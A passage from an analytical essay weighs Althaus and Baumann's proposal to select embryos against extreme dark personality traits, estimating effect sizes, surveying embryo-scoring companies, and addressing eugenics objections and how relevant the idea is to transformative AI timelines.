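| Correlation between score and trait | Average reduction from choosing the best of ten | Extreme people among children chosen this way | Extreme people the cut-off would exclude |
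|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 standard deviations | 0.74% | 2% |
| 0.17 | 0.19 standard deviations | 0.57% | 3% |
| 0.30 | 0.33 standard deviations | 0.35% | 6% |

The cut-off would exclude very few of the people highest in the trait. At a correlation of 0.1, people in the top 1% for the trait have genetic scores only 0.27 standard deviations above the mean on average, around the 61st percentile, so nearly all of them would pass. Even at a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the most that common variants could give for personality, 94% of them would pass.

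Choosing the best of ten works better. With the weakest score in the table, it makes extreme people about a quarter less common among the children. It also slightly lowers everyone's expected level, but by much less than the one or two standard deviations that Althaus and Baumann thought might start to do more harm than good.

In practice the benefit would be smaller. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. With five, the reduction at a correlation of 0.1 falls from 0.11 to 0.08 standard deviations. Most parents would also care about disease, and perhaps height or intelligence. If they gave equal weight to two unrelated scores, they would get only about 71% of the improvement in each that they could get by selecting on it alone.

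IVF accounts for 2–8% of births in several Western countries. If it accounted for 5%, and every couple using it used the weakest score to choose the best of ten embryos, the next generation would have only about 1.3% fewer people with extreme dark traits.

A sperm bank could do slightly more without DNA tests. If additive genetic effects account for 30% of the differences in a trait, a donor who is one standard deviation below average lowers the child's expected level by 0.15 standard deviations. But the sperm bank would have to measure the donor's personality, and paid donors have a reason to lie.

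Selection could have much larger effects in a small project to create exceptionally intelligent people, because the project could select every child and perhaps use iterated selection. Ten rounds that each lowered the trait by 0.11 standard deviations would reduce the share of extreme people from one in 100 to about one in 3,000. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since useful variation would run out and scores would become less accurate over the generations. Still, it supports Althaus and Baumann's decision to focus on such projects rather than on ordinary parents.

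### What companies offer

In 2020 Althaus and Baumann noted that some services screened embryos for intelligence as well as genetic diseases, but that none screened for dark traits. The market has grown since then, and in 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began advertising a service that lets parents compare embryos by predicted height and IQ as well as disease risk.

At least one company has considered scoring embryos for dark traits. In October 2024 The Guardian reported on undercover recordings of staff at Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up that was selling couples predictions of their embryos' IQs. Its chief executive, Michael Christensen, speculated that it might later offer personality scores, including for the "dark triad". It is unclear whether any company now sells scores for dark traits, and the published research would support only very weak predictions.

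### Objections and replies

Many people object to genetic selection because of the history of eugenics. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, often because officials judged them mentally unfit. A 1935 Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilise people repeatedly convicted of serious crimes. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1942 in the case of Jack Skinner, who had stolen chickens and committed armed robbery. The law covered theft like Skinner's but exempted embezzlement, which depends more on gaining people's trust.

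Althaus and Baumann acknowledged that people had committed numerous atrocities while trying to create better humans, but answered that their proposal applied only if enhancement happened anyway. Parents choosing among their own embryos is also very different from a state sterilising prisoners. Some danger remains, because the prospect of preventing future Hitlers could make enhancement itself more respectable. Althaus and Baumann admitted that merely raising the possibility might inspire misuse.

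Althaus and Baumann were particularly worried that a dictatorship might select against independence and rebellion by labelling them "antisocial tendencies". This could happen even without a deliberate plan, since a score that researchers in a police state built from arrest records would partly measure willingness to protest. Althaus and Baumann warned that using criminal records to get larger samples could easily backfire. For now, the weakness of the scores also protects against this, since a regime could make people obedient much more quickly through schools, propaganda and the police.

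Althaus and Baumann accepted that some narcissism and Machiavellianism may help entrepreneurs and politicians, that very trusting people are easy to exploit, and that society benefits from a variety of personalities, so they wanted to reduce only the extremes. They also appealed to the reversal test, an argument by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Under this test, someone who thinks that both more and less of a trait would make things worse should explain why the present amount is about right, and it is hard to see why the present number of extreme sadists is about right.

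Some suffering-focused researchers thought it might be best to select only against sadism. However, dark traits share some of their genetic causes, so selecting against one tends to reduce the others. This makes selection more reliable if all the traits are harmful, but it could also remove useful ones.

A commenter on Althaus and Baumann's essay thought the proposal assumed too simple a path from genes to traits to behaviour, and suggested that malevolence develops through a person's interactions with others. A 99th-percentile cut-off may also be too high. If Hitler, Stalin and Mao were only in the top 10% for dark traits, it could have missed all three, even with a perfectly accurate score.

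Time is a more serious obstacle to reducing AI risk this way. A child conceived in 2027 will be about 40 in 2068, and few people lead a government or a major company when much younger than that. Many forecasters expect transformative AI decades before 2068. The first leaders to control it are almost certainly alive already, so embryo selection can't affect their personalities.

One reader also doubted that early genetic research would help much, because larger studies with better technology would replace it before powerful selection methods arrived. The reply was that this was plausible but far from certain, that simple embryo selection was already possible, and that people might need decades to gain the expertise and influence to affect how others used it. This is a reasonable argument for a few careers in genetics or bioethics if transformative AI is a long way off, but a weak one if it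 arrives within the next 20 years.
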